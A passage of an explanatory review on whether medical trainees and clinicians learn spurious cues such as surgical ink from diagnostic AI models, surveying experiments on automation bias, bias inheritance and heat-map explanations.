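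Participants had memorised irrelevant details of particular X-rays, such as a slightly darker rib cage, and linked them to the right answer, even though the feedback showed them exactly where the tumour was. They resemble the student who remembers the model's verdicts on particular moles but has not started using ink as a cue. The experiment does not show that people would ignore a background feature that recurred beside many tumours, because its X-rays seem to have had no such feature. The researchers had removed the patient labels, which could have been one.

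Some background information in medical images is worth learning. Sha and colleagues cite experiments in which expert mammogram readers could tell better than chance whether a woman had cancer in one breast from an image of the other, healthy one. So a doctor who uses the surroundings of a lesion is taking a shortcut only if those surroundings reflect how the image was taken rather than the disease.

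People also learn regularities while doing something else. In *Contextual cueing*, Chun and Jiang (1998) had 108 people across six experiments search for a target among other objects on a screen. Half of the layouts recurred throughout the session, each with its target in the same place every time. People found the target faster in those layouts, and in experiments of this kind they often can't tell repeated layouts from new ones. A radiologist could similarly learn where to look from the layout of a scan without realising it. But the repeated layouts in these experiments correctly predicted where the target was, and learning where to look is quite different from learning how to label what one finds.

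In 2001 Watanabe, Náñez and Sasaki had people identify letters in the middle of a screen while faint dots drifted in the background. The drift was too weak for them to notice, but after repeated exposure they were better at recognising its direction in a later test.

Seitz and Watanabe (2003), in *Is subliminal learning really passive?*, tested whether exposure alone was enough for learning. They showed people four directions of motion equally often, but one direction always appeared together with the letters people were looking for. People improved only on that direction. Seitz and Watanabe suggest that spotting a target produces an internal reward, which strengthens learning of whatever else is in view. A student who correctly spots a melanoma with ink beside it might therefore become more sensitive to ink, even though nobody rewarded her for noticing it.

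This is weak support for the idea that people would adopt ink. The main result came from five people, who got better at seeing the drift but did not start to use it as a sign of anything. Ink is also very easy to see, which may make this kind of learning less likely. *Filtering mechanisms in early visual cortex*, a conference abstract, reports that people learned an irrelevant motion when it was near the limit of what they could see, but not when it was obvious. Activity in the part of the brain that responded to the obvious motion was lower, as if the brain had filtered it out. If ink does influence a student, she has probably noticed it and thinks it means something.

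### Features that people miss

Networks can learn cues that people fail to learn even with help. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, taught people and networks to sort artificial figures, made of coloured patches in five bars, into five categories. In most of the experiments, two features indicated the category. One was always the overall shape the bars made. The other was the colour of one bar, the position and colour of one patch, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure. People saw each figure for one second and were told the right answer after each of 300 training trials.

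To find out which feature someone was using, the researchers included test figures that had only one of the two features, or that combined the shape from one category with the second feature from another. Showing a mole with and without ink works the same way.

People relied on shape. When a figure had no coherent shape and they had only the colour of a bar, the position of a patch or the patch size to go by, they were right 20% to 24% of the time, and guessing would give 20%. They did no better when shape was missing from a fifth of the training figures and the other feature was always present. The networks preferred the other features to begin with, and relied on them almost entirely once those features were more reliable than shape.

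The results were different for the colour of the whole figure. When colour was as good a guide as shape, 13 of the 25 participants relied mainly on colour and 12 on shape. When colour was the better guide, 18 relied on it. Hardly anyone learned both. The Rescorla-Wagner rule does not predict this split, because under the rule two equally noticeable cues that always appear together should share the association. The rule may describe the average of a group better than it describes any one learner. If so, a class could show a modest average reliance on ink because a few students depend on it heavily and the rest ignore it.

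Malhotra and colleagues then took the shape away, so that participants had only one useful feature to find. Those who could use the colour of the whole figure got 98.7% of the test figures right, and those who could use patch size got 52.4%. Those who had to use the colour of one bar or the position of one patch were still at chance, and they could not do it even when the researchers named the feature, showed examples, tripled the viewing time and offered more money. The networks learned all four features.

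A separate check confirmed that participants could see the patches. Malhotra and colleagues think the difficulty lay in memory, where networks have no comparable limit. To learn that a red bar means category one, a person has to keep track of five colours at once, compare them with the colours in earlier figures and discard the ones that don't recur.

Ink is a much simpler cue. It is a single colour that hardly ever occurs naturally in skin, and people only have to remember whether it is present or absent. That makes it more like the colour of the whole figure, which people learned quickly, than like one bar among five. But ink is usually beside the mole, and people in these experiments tended to stick with a feature for as long as it worked. A student who is doing well by looking at the mole itself may never have reason to look at the skin around it.

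The experiments used unfamiliar figures, short viewing times and a few hundred trials, so they don't show that people are generally immune to what networks learn. Malhotra and colleagues accept that with much more practice some people might switch to a better feature, at least for patch size. A radiologist who has read tens of thousands of scans has had far more practice than anyone in these experiments. *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (2026), which compares children with neural networks, warns that apparent similarities and differences between the two depend on which conditions researchers compare.

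### Which cues a trainee is likely to pick up

This evidence comes from related problems, so it supports predictions about trainees, not conclusions. Surgical ink looks like a strong candidate for a false cue that trainees could learn. It is easy to see and name, and it appears beside some moles but not others, so trainees can compare the two. A link between ink and cancer also makes medical sense. The pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads that influenced OpenFlamingo's answers about chest X-rays share these properties. The coloured patches that some clinics stick beside a lesion are just as visible, but their link to cancer is less medically plausible.

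Of these properties, whether the feature makes medical sense probably matters most. King and Koehler's participants underrated nearly perfect correlations that did not fit their expectations, so people could easily miss a model's strong response to a meaningless feature. Having a name for the feature seems to matter less. It didn't help participants in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments, and perceptual learning often involves features that people can't put into words. A name might still help a trainee turn a hunch into a rule and repeat it to colleagues.

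A student who knows why a mole was marked with ink might connect the ink with melanoma, or might discount it because it only records another doctor's opinion. The student most at risk may be one who has noticed that marked moles are often dangerous but has not thought about who marks them or why.

Trainees seem much less likely to pick up faint differences in texture or brightness between scanners, or a combination of small details that each mean little alone. It is harder to judge whether they would learn to use the metal token that revealed the hospital in the pneumonia X-rays. Anyone can see the token, but it has no obvious connection to the lungs, and most people would have no reason to keep track of it. A trainee who worked with that network might still remember some of its wrong answers, or become too quick to see pneumonia in general, without connecting either effect to the token.

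## Learning errors from a model's answers

The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts that a student who treats a model's answers as correct will learn its mistakes too. Psychologists have tested this mainly with invented diseases and simple pictures. These tasks are unlike medicine, but they let researchers control exactly where the AI goes wrong, and participants have no prior knowledge to rely on.

### An AI that always failed on one kind of sample

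In the three experiments by Vicente and Matute, people looked at pictures of tissue samples and decided whether each patient had Lindsay syndrome, a fictional disease. Each sample was a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells in a random arrangement that never repeated. Samples with more dark cells were positive and those with more light cells were negative, but half of the participants learned the rule with the colours swapped. The analysis included only people who had classified at least five of six practice samples correctly.

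The researchers simulated the AI's advice with a label above each sample. They made the label wrong for every sample with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, marking these negative samples as positive. The label was right for all other proportions, including the mirror-image samples with 60% dark cells. In the first experiment, 50 of the 60 labels were correct, including the first ten, which gave participants time to get used to trusting them.

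The 40/60 samples were not hard, since psychology students who worked alone got an average of 0.7 out of ten wrong. Students who saw the AI's labels got an average of 2.2 wrong, an effect known as automation bias.

The other two experiments, each with nearly 200 people recruited online, added a phase without the AI. In Experiment 2, half of the participants classified 60 samples with the AI and half without it, and then everyone classified 25 new samples alone. In Experiment 3, everyone classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 alone, with one group starting with the AI and the other starting alone. The screen made clear when the AI was off. The table shows how often each group got the 40/60 samples wrong.

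| Group | Experiment 2, first phase | Experiment 2, second phase | Experiment 3, first phase | Experiment 3, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started with the AI | 35% (AI on) | 18% (AI off) | 37% (AI on) | 33% (AI off) |
| Started alone | 6% (AI off) | 5% (AI off) | 7% (AI off) | 37% (AI on) |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its mistake on new samples after it was gone, an effect called bias inheritance. In Experiment 2, the AI raised their error rate relative to the other group by 29 percentage points while it was on and by 13 points afterwards. In Experiment 3, it raised the rate by 30 points while it was on and by 26 afterwards. It isn't clear why more of the effect persisted in Experiment 3. The AI was wrong more often there, on ten of 40 samples, so one might expect people to have trusted it less.

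Error rates also varied widely between people. In Experiment 2, the mean was 18% and the standard deviation was 31 points, so many participants must have made few or none of these errors, while others made them on most of the samples.

The bias spread to samples that the AI had never labelled. In the phase without the AI, both experiments included some samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the rule does not classify. People who had used the AI called more of these positive, which was the direction of the AI's mistakes. In Experiment 2, they called 58% positive, compared with 43% in the other group, and in Experiment 3, they called 74% positive, compared with 53%.

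When the researchers asked at the end, 58% of those who had used the AI in Experiment 2 said they had detected errors in its advice, as did 81% of everyone in Experiment 3. In Experiment 3, some people must have known that the AI made mistakes and still repeated them, perhaps because they had not worked out which samples it got wrong. If only the 19% who noticed nothing had made errors, the average error rate on the 40/60 samples while the AI was on could not have exceeded 19%, and it was 37%. In Experiment 2, it is possible that only the people who noticed nothing followed the AI's wrong advice.

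Doing the task alone first did not help people resist the AI, contrary to what Vicente and Matute had expected. Their error rate rose from 7% to 37% when the AI was turned on, the same rate as people who had it from the start. The experiment ended before the AI was turned off again, so it does not show whether they would have kept making the errors without it. Earlier practice might still protect people from bias inheritance, even though it did not reduce automation bias.

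### Why the errors outlasted the AI

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People who had relied on the labels may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned a new criterion from the labels for what counts as positive.

If people were only slow to readjust, the errors should have faded as they got back into practice. In Experiment 3, they did not fall significantly, either when the AI was turned off or over the 40 samples that followed. Slow readjustment is also hard to square with the direction of the errors. A sample with 60% dark cells is as close to an even split as one with 40%, so a careless participant should get both wrong about equally often. Yet after the AI was turned off, participants got only 1% to 2% of the samples with 60% dark cells wrong.

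A new criterion fits the results better. Suppose a participant had started calling a sample positive once about 40% of its cells were dark. She would get the 40/60 samples wrong, call most of the evenly split samples positive and have no trouble with the 60/40 ones. She might also make an occasional mistake on samples with 30% dark cells, which the AI had always labelled correctly. In Experiment 3, errors on those samples rose from 1% with the AI on to 5% with it off. The experiments can't show whether participants believed that such samples were diseased or had just got into the habit of answering "positive" when in doubt.

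Either way, the AI's error was in its cut-off on the relevant feature, so participants had no irrelevant feature to adopt. For the student judging moles, a lower cut-off means she has become more suspicious of moles in general, but she could still give no weight to ink.

Doctors have raised other doubts about how far the results apply to medicine. In Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, Joseph Kvedar, a professor of dermatology at Harvard Medical School, praised the design of the experiments as psychology but said they had very limited implications for physicians, because they involved neither trained professionals nor approved software. Keith Dreyer of the American College of Radiology's Data Science Institute thought the premise did not match medical imaging.

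*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Vicente and colleagues found the same effect in medical trainees. The trainees repeated the AI's systematic error when they later made decisions without the AI, but they were also slightly more accurate on the kinds of cases it had got right. The error was again a misplaced cut-off between dark and light, so this experiment did not involve an irrelevant cue either.

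In the 2023 experiments, participants worked unaided immediately after the AI phase, so the results show that the bias persists after the advice stops, but not whether it lasts for days. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* found that a warning weakens the bias.

### Drifting towards the AI's answers

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found a similar drift with different tasks. In their first experiment, people saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and said whether they were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but an initial group of 50 people called 53% of all the sets more sad, a slight bias.

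The researchers then trained a neural network on those people's 5,000 answers. It called 65% of new sets sad, so it had exaggerated the bias in its training data. To find out why, they retrained it on other labels with a 3-point tilt towards sad. The network reproduced the tilt when the labels were otherwise accurate, but called every set sad when they were otherwise random. Random labels gave it nothing else to learn from, so always answering "sad" was the best available strategy. For much the same reason, ink has the most influence on how doubtful moles are classified.

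A new group of 50 people then worked with this network. For each set of faces, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. They switched about a third of the time when the network disagreed. Glickman and Sharot were mainly interested in people's first answers, which they could not have copied from the network because they had not yet seen its answer for those faces. Participants had called 49.9% of the sets sad before they started working with the network. Once they were working with it, their first answer was "sad" for 50.7% of the sets in the first block of trials and 61.4% in the last.

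Other groups got answers from people instead of the network, and some groups were misled about the source. The last column of the table shows how far participants' own first answers moved towards "sad" compared with their answers before they had a partner.

| Source of the partner's answers | What participants believed | Switched when the partner disagreed | Rise in "sad" answers, in percentage points |
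|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Network | 32.7% | 6.4 |
| Network | Person | 16.8% | 3.9 |
| People | Network | 31.8% | 2.5 |
| People | People | 11.3% | 0.9 (not significant) |

People were much more willing to switch when they thought the answers came from an AI, whether or not they did. The slower drift in their own judgement also depended on the answers themselves. The human partners called about 55% of sets sad, a weaker bias than the network's, so there was less bias to learn from them. Glickman and Sharot add that an AI's judgements vary less from case to case than a person's, which makes any bias in them easier to learn. By that reasoning, people would learn the shortcut more easily from a model that flags nearly every inked mole than from a colleague who is wary of ink only some of the time.

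In the second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. They worked with three simple algorithms in turn. One was always right, one gave estimates about 25 points too high, and one was right on average but erratic. Participants again answered first. With the biased algorithm, their own estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, compared with 0.6 points before they worked with any algorithm. In a follow-up, 50 people used only the biased algorithm, and for longer. Their bias reached about 5 points, which was still only a fraction of the algorithm's error.

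Participants learned from the accurate algorithm too. Their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5, and in a longer follow-up it fell by 3.6 points. They said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the researchers measured equal influence. Students' own accounts of what they have learned from a model may therefore be unreliable, especially where the model is wrong.

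These tests were not unaided, because participants knew they were about to see the AI's answer. Some may have tried to match it in advance without changing their minds about the faces or the dots. Glickman and Sharot also leave open how long the effect lasts. As with the tissue samples, people shifted their answers in one direction without starting to use a new feature.

### Learning from a mostly accurate model

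Most of what people learn from a good model is correct. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 576 medical novices at a large teaching hospital in China learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. In the first, the researchers randomly assigned novices to have AI assistance during training, during later diagnosis, at both stages or at neither. Novices who had trained with the AI made more accurate diagnoses later, even when they worked without it. The task is much closer to clinical learning than judging coloured cells or moving dots.

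Training with the AI had a drawback in the study by He and colleagues. Novices who had the AI in training were more likely to make the same mistakes as one another than novices who had it only while making diagnoses. This would be expected if they had all learned the AI's errors, but they might also have learned the same sound but incomplete rule from it, and so failed on the same difficult scans. The study compared the novices with each other, but telling these explanations apart would require checking whether their mistakes fell on the scans that the AI got wrong, and whether they gave the AI's wrong answer.

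In the second experiment, by contrast, novices who used the AI for an early round of diagnoses did better in a later round without it, and shared fewer mistakes. So a model does not always make its users more alike, and when they use it seems to matter. This may be because people who have already begun to form their own view of what cancer looks like can compare the AI's answers with it. But people in the tissue-sample experiments had a good rule before the AI's labels misled them, which is a reason to be cautious about this explanation.

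### Doctors who could see the outcomes

In the tissue-sample experiments, nobody told participants whether a patient really had the disease. Real doctors often find out eventually, and that could correct errors they learned from a model. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with people who said they were practising physicians, recruited through an online survey platform.

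The physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with a rare disease. An AI had classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The classification was worthless because, in both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

The 105 physicians in the first experiment had an average of 13 years of experience. They gave the drug to 89% of the patients classified as highly sensitive and 56% of the others, then rated how well it worked in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. The physicians' ratings averaged 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. The favourable label seems to have inflated the first rating.

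In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the right answer was zero. The AI doesn't account for all of this error, because people tend to credit a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway. But the gap between the two ratings must come from the labels, since nothing else distinguished the groups.

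The outcomes did not correct the physicians, partly because their own choices shaped what they saw. In the first experiment, at the average treatment rates, a physician would have seen about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover, compared with 14 of the 30 others. This difference arose because more of the first group got the drug, but it looks like confirmation of the AI's classification. The physician would also have left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, far too few to show what happens without the drug.

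In the second experiment, about 21 patients would have recovered in each group, so the totals gave no such false support. However, about 16 of the "highly sensitive" patients took the drug and then recovered, compared with about 8 of the others. People tend to pay most attention to cases where the cue and the outcome occur together, and someone who did so would see twice as much evidence for the drug in the "highly sensitive" group.

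The same thing could happen with ink. In the clinic where a nurse marks every second mole, 100 melanomas have ink beside them and 100 do not. Suppose a doctor who has worked with the faulty model sends 80% of the inked moles for biopsy and 40% of the clean ones. The biopsies will find 80 melanomas among the inked moles and 40 among the clean ones. Each result is accurate, but together they appear to support the shortcut. To notice the error, she would have to compare the share of biopsies that found melanoma, which is 20% for both kinds of mole. Biopsy results are reliable feedback on the moles she tests, but the model can influence which moles she tests.

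Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians' behaviour may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease or the drug, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Many probably assumed that someone had already validated the AI. Sixty patients are also little evidence against a system that might be based on thousands. But deference is a better excuse for how the physicians treated patients than for how they rated the drug, because they were rating effects they had just had the chance to observe.

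Physicians who thought this AI was reliable, or who liked AI in general, did not follow its labels significantly more than other physicians. In the tissue-sample experiments, people who rated the AI as more accurate made more of its errors in Experiments 1 and 2, but not in Experiment 3. It would therefore be hard to use doctors' stated trust in AI to predict which of them are most likely to learn a faulty model's errors.

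The experiments show that outcomes can fail to correct an AI's influence while it is in use. Because every patient the physicians treated had a label, the experiments do not test whether that influence would carry over to patients the AI had not classified.

### A nurse practitioner and a kidney model

Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner in Toronto, learned to anticipate a kidney model's output in a real clinic, where she was exposed to it for several years. Kwong and colleagues described her case in *When the Model Trains You* (*NEJM AI*, 2024), which distinguishes two forms of induced belief revision. SickKids explains both forms in its account of the work.

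Data-induced belief revision comes from collecting and labelling the data behind a model. A clinician who sorts thousands of scans by outcome may unconsciously learn which features go with which outcomes, and this could happen before anyone has trained a model. A student who helped to label the invented archive, where ink does go with melanoma, could learn to treat ink as a sign of melanoma.

Model-induced belief revision comes from repeatedly seeing a model's inputs and outputs, and could lead people to learn a shortcut that the model has exaggerated or invented. Hiding the outputs would prevent this, but not data-induced belief revision. Someone like Rickard, who works closely with a project, may well be exposed to both.

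A silent trial normally hides the model's outputs from clinicians, as *The silent trial* explains when describing a trial of a model for the same kidney condition in infants. But Rickard, who also oversaw the model, became familiar with its behaviour. A trial that allows this may underestimate what the model adds, because the model is compared with a clinician who has already learned from it.

The value of what Rickard learned from the model would depend heavily on when she learned it. The model in *The silent trial* had an area under the curve of 0.90 in development, but this fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, on new patients. The team traced the drop to changes in the patients' ages, which kidney was blocked, and the image format. After corrections, the figure was between 0.85 and 0.91. If this was the model Rickard knew, someone who picked up its patterns before the corrections would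 have learned something useless, while someone who did so afterwards might have learned a lot.

SickKids reports that Rickard's referrals for invasive scans fell without any other change to her practice, and that the team regards her improvement as a direct result of exposure to the model. One clinician without a control cannot establish that. She ran a clinic that saw up to 100 children a month, and she could presumably find out what the invasive scan showed for most of the children she referred. Those results are good feedback, and she would have had them without the model. The mix of patients and general opinion about who needs the scan may also have changed over the three years. Comparing her with a colleague who read similar ultrasounds over the same period without seeing the model would have given some idea of how much of the fall had other causes.

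Nor is a fall in referrals necessarily an improvement. That depends on whether the children she stopped referring needed the scan.

The case raises a distinction that the experiments mostly miss, between predicting a model's answer and agreeing with it. A dermatologist might know that a model will flag a mole because of the ink, and ignore the flag for that reason. She has learned the shortcut as a fact about the model, which makes her a better reviewer of its answers. To find out whether she has adopted the shortcut herself, researchers have to ask for her own judgment of the mole, not her prediction of the model's answer.

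### The missing experiment

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether people who learn with an AI that relies on a feature unrelated to the disease use that feature themselves when the AI is off. Several studies come close.

In a 2026 experiment by Cabitza and Vicente, which Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss, some cases depended on a diagnostic criterion that participants did not know about. Their later accuracy on such cases without the AI varied with the kind of AI support they had received, especially with whether they got feedback after each case. Cabitza and Vicente conclude that knowledge had passed from the AI to the participants. If so, people can pick up a criterion from an AI without anyone explaining it, as the student would have to do with ink.

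Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that participants may not have become better at telling cases apart, but merely changed how readily they give a certain answer. Overall accuracy can't distinguish the two. For instance, if all the cases governed by the hidden criterion were positive, a participant who had learned the criterion would get more of them right, but so would one who had started to answer "positive" more often. And even if participants did learn the criterion, it was correct, so learning it would be a success for the AI as a teacher.

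The closest result on an irrelevant feature comes from outside medicine. In their third experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the pictures showed White men. They then showed 100 people photographs of six individuals, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and asked who was most likely to be a financial manager. Participants made this choice many times, both before and after seeing a series of Stable Diffusion's pictures for 1.5 seconds each.

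The share of choices that went to White men rose from 32% to 38%. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns instead of AI pictures, it went from 28% to 27%. The second round of choices was an unaided test, with no AI pictures on the screen, but it was also an immediate one. After seeing a visible feature go together with a category in an AI's output, people gave that feature more weight.

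This study differs from the ink case in important ways. The question was who was most likely to have a certain job, which invites people to think about how common different groups are in that job, and it had no correct answer for any particular photograph. Participants also favoured White men from the beginning, choosing them more often than the roughly 17% expected if they had chosen equally among the six individuals. The pictures strengthened a stereotype that people already had. A student might respond in the same way if they already half-believe that marked moles are dangerous, but might not otherwise.

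A direct test could use Vicente and Matute's task with a few changes, and would not need patients or a real model. Researchers could add a pen mark to the edge of half of the positive tissue samples and half of the negative ones, and have the AI label every marked sample positive. Participants would later classify new samples alone, each with and without the mark. A control group that had seen the original samples without the AI would take the same test.

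The mark should have a plausible explanation, as surgical ink does. Participants could be told, for instance, that a pathologist draws it on samples that look worrying. It would also be better not to tell them the rule about dark and light cells at the start, because a student still learning what melanoma looks like does not yet have a rule that works.

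## Learning cues from a model's explanations

A student who sees only a model's predictions has to work out for herself what they depend on. Many medical models also provide an explanation, such as a heat map, a few similar cases or a paragraph of text. If the model relies on surgical ink, an explanation could reveal this. For example, a heat map that highlights a pen mark is a good reason to distrust the prediction. But the explanation could also teach her the shortcut faster by drawing her attention to the ink.

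### How heat maps work

Grad-CAM is one of the most popular methods for making heat maps. By its last stages, a typical image network has reduced a photograph to several hundred coarse grids, often of 7 by 7 squares. Each grid records how strongly one visual pattern appears in each part of the photograph. The patterns emerge during training and many are hard to name, but one might be violet colour and another a ragged edge.

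Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for a diagnosis, such as melanoma, would rise if a pattern were slightly stronger. The average over all the squares is the pattern's weight. The heat in each square is then:

heat = sum over all patterns of (weight × strength of the pattern in that square)

The method replaces negative totals with zero, stretches the grid to the size of the photograph and colours it in.

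Suppose violet has a weight of 0.5 and ragged edges have a weight of 0.3. A square with ink in it has a violet strength of 4 and no ragged edge, so its heat is 2.0. A square on the mole's border has a ragged-edge strength of 3 and no violet, so its heat is 0.9. The map is therefore brightest over the ink.

The heat map adds the patterns together, so it doesn't show which of them produced the heat. A square could also reach 2.0 because of a hair or wrinkled skin. The squares are large, each 32 pixels wide in a photograph 224 pixels wide, so ink that touches a mole may share a square with it. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, notes that heat maps can show users where an AI is attending but not what it does with the information there.

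The calculation doesn't refer to the disease either. It uses weights learned in training, which rewards any feature that correlates with the diagnosis. Judging whether the model should have used the highlighted region requires medical knowledge that the map doesn't contain.

### A useful cue outside the lesion

In at least one case, researchers used heat maps to find a cue worth teaching. Actinic keratoses are rough patches of skin that develop after years of sun exposure, and some become cancerous. AI had been much better than human experts at recognising the pigmented kind, and Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) looked for the reason in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*. They made Grad-CAM heat maps for every image in the HAM10000 collection and compared the average heat outside each lesion with the average heat inside it. The ratio of outside to inside was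 0.48 for actinic keratoses and 0.32 for other diagnoses. The network still relied more on the lesion than on its surroundings, but it relied on the surroundings more for keratoses than for other diagnoses.

The researchers had to work out the reason, which is that sunlight causes actinic keratoses, so the skin around them is always sun-damaged, while the skin around other lesions often is not. Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler say in a post about the work, *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, that they suspected doctors concentrate on the lesion and miss the damage around it.

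They tested the idea on fourth-year medical students in Vienna who had not yet learned to detect skin cancer. The students heard a 30-minute introduction to dermoscopy and then diagnosed 25 lesions. The lecturer then told them to look for sun damage in the skin around actinic keratoses, and they retook the test. Among the 189 students in the analysis, correct diagnoses rose from 32.5% to 47.3% for actinic keratoses and from 55.2% to 59.1% overall.

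No control group repeated the test without the extra advice, so practice could account for some of the improvement. But practice should have helped with every kind of lesion, and nearly all of the improvement apparently came from the six keratosis lesions out of 25. A gain of 14.8 percentage points on those six adds about 3.6 points to the overall score, which rose by 3.9. This also suggests that students were not just answering "actinic keratosis" more often, because that would have lowered their scores on the other 19 lesions.

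The test used photographs the students had just seen. It also came immediately after the advice, so it does not show whether they still used the cue a week later. However, the students answered without seeing the network's verdicts or heat maps. They had learned the cue from a lecturer, who had a name for it and a medical reason to believe in it.

### Why the lesson could have been about ink

Sun damage and surgical ink can look much the same on a heat map, because both appear as a warm area beside the lesion. Tschandl and colleagues point out that attention to the background is not necessarily a Clever Hans effect, since some background features, such as sun damage, are relevant to the diagnosis.

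Sunlight causes both skin damage and the keratosis in every clinic, but the link between ink and melanoma depends on which moles the local doctors choose to mark. Even a valid cue can be more useful in some places than others. Tschandl and colleagues describe the patients in their Australian images as typically having chronic sun damage, so for these patients, sun damage is presumably less helpful in distinguishing keratoses from other lesions.

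The lecturer can't use better test scores to tell these cues apart, because a class that learned to look for ink would also do better on photographs from the invented archive. She would have a heat map, a rule that students could remember and higher marks, but no medical reason for the rule.

A dermatologist would almost certainly recognise ink and leave it out of the lecture. Less obvious features are a greater risk. If heat maps highlighted a slight redness that came from one clinic's camera, a teacher could easily think of a medical explanation for it, much as the clinical psychologists in the Chapmans' study found meaning in the eyes of a drawing.

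The researchers had other advantages over a student who learns directly from heat maps. They compared maps of thousands of lesions across seven diagnostic categories, and used outlines of each lesion to measure the heat inside and outside it. The student would see one map at a time and have to notice by eye that the skin around the lesion was a little warmer for one diagnosis than for the rest.

### Whether people notice a bad cue

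Tschandl and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong AI advice given without an explanation. They asked 155 people, from beginners to experts, to diagnose lesions alone and then again after seeing the network's probabilities for seven diagnoses. For some images, the researchers rearranged the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest one. Unaltered advice raised accuracy by a median of 9.5 percentage points, while altered advice lowered it by 6.3. Every experience group, including the experts, did worse with the altered advice.

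This is evidence of automation bias. The design could hardly have produced evidence of anything else, because the wrong diagnoses were random and followed no rule that anyone could have learned. Tschandl and colleagues left open whether explanations would protect people from bad advice.

Jabbour and colleagues tested that in a study published in *JAMA* in 2023. Clinicians read nine accounts of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They judged two of the cases without AI, as a baseline (HealthDay, 2023). OR Manager's *Study: AI model explanations fail to combat bias* (2023) reports that 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants took part, and that half of them saw an explanation with each AI decision.

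The explanations were images that highlighted what the model had supposedly used. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the images for the deliberately biased models highlighted features irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who understood the images could have seen that the model was relying on the wrong part of the X-ray.

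Few clinicians seem to have benefited from the explanations. The University of Michigan reports that their accuracy without AI was about 73%. According to Healthcare Dive, a standard model raised that by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 with explanations, while a biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations recovered only 2.3 of those points, a difference that could be due to chance.

Sarah Jabbour, the first author, said the difficulty is that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A clinician has to see that the colour lies over bone, realise that bone is irrelevant to pneumonia, and conclude that the verdict is unreliable. The clinician has to do this while diagnosing the patient.

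Whether people are judging the AI or the image may matter a great deal. Müller's review covers 68 experiments on how heat maps affect people's performance. Heat maps usually helped people judge the AI, for instance by predicting its mistakes, only when the AI was wrong. They usually helped people judge the image, as a doctor does when diagnosing a patient, only when the AI was right. Often they made no difference. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates one experiment with 35 neurosurgeons as relatively reliable. The neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% when they also had heat maps. The increase from adding heat maps was not statistically significant.

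### Looking for a fault in the model

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help people whose only job is to find a fault in the model. The researchers trained networks to rely on a feature they had added to the pictures: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a slight blur in the background. They confirmed the reliance by adding the feature to pictures that the network had put in some other category. They counted a network as a shortcut model if it switched to the category that went with the feature more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every feature.

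They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants saw heat maps, some saw the training pictures that had most influenced each answer, and some saw scores for how much the model relied on named concepts. A control group saw only the model's predictions. The researchers told some participants about possible irrelevant signals and left the others to discover them.

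Among participants who had not been warned about the irrelevant signals, the control group gave shortcut models a median rating of 4. Each kind of explanation lowered that to 3, which indicates hesitation. Among participants who knew about the signals, only those shown concept scores rejected the shortcut models, with a median of 2. Those shown heat maps still gave them a 3.

Adebayo and colleagues also analysed the explanations directly and found two problems with heat maps. First, a map can reveal reliance on a hospital tag only if there is a tag in the picture. The same must be true of ink. Only about one in 40 photographs in the ISIC archive has ink in it, so a student who checked ten maps at random would have a 78% chance of seeing no ink. Second, maps tended to highlight the tag even for networks that did not rely on it. A student could therefore see ink highlighted and wrongly conclude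 that it matters to the model.

The blur was harder to detect than the tag or the stripes, even with methods that tested for it specifically. Ink is more like the tag than like the blur, so Adebayo and colleagues' results suggest that people with the right tool could detect it if someone already suspected it.

To catch a shortcut, people have to notice what a model uses and recognize that it is a problem. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, showed 59 people pictures of trespassers near railway tracks and a simulated AI's decision about whether each situation was dangerous. As an explanation, participants also saw five other pictures that the AI supposedly treated as similar. If all five had the same background as the original, the AI was presumably using the background. An instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity raises doubts about whether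 an AI will work on new images.

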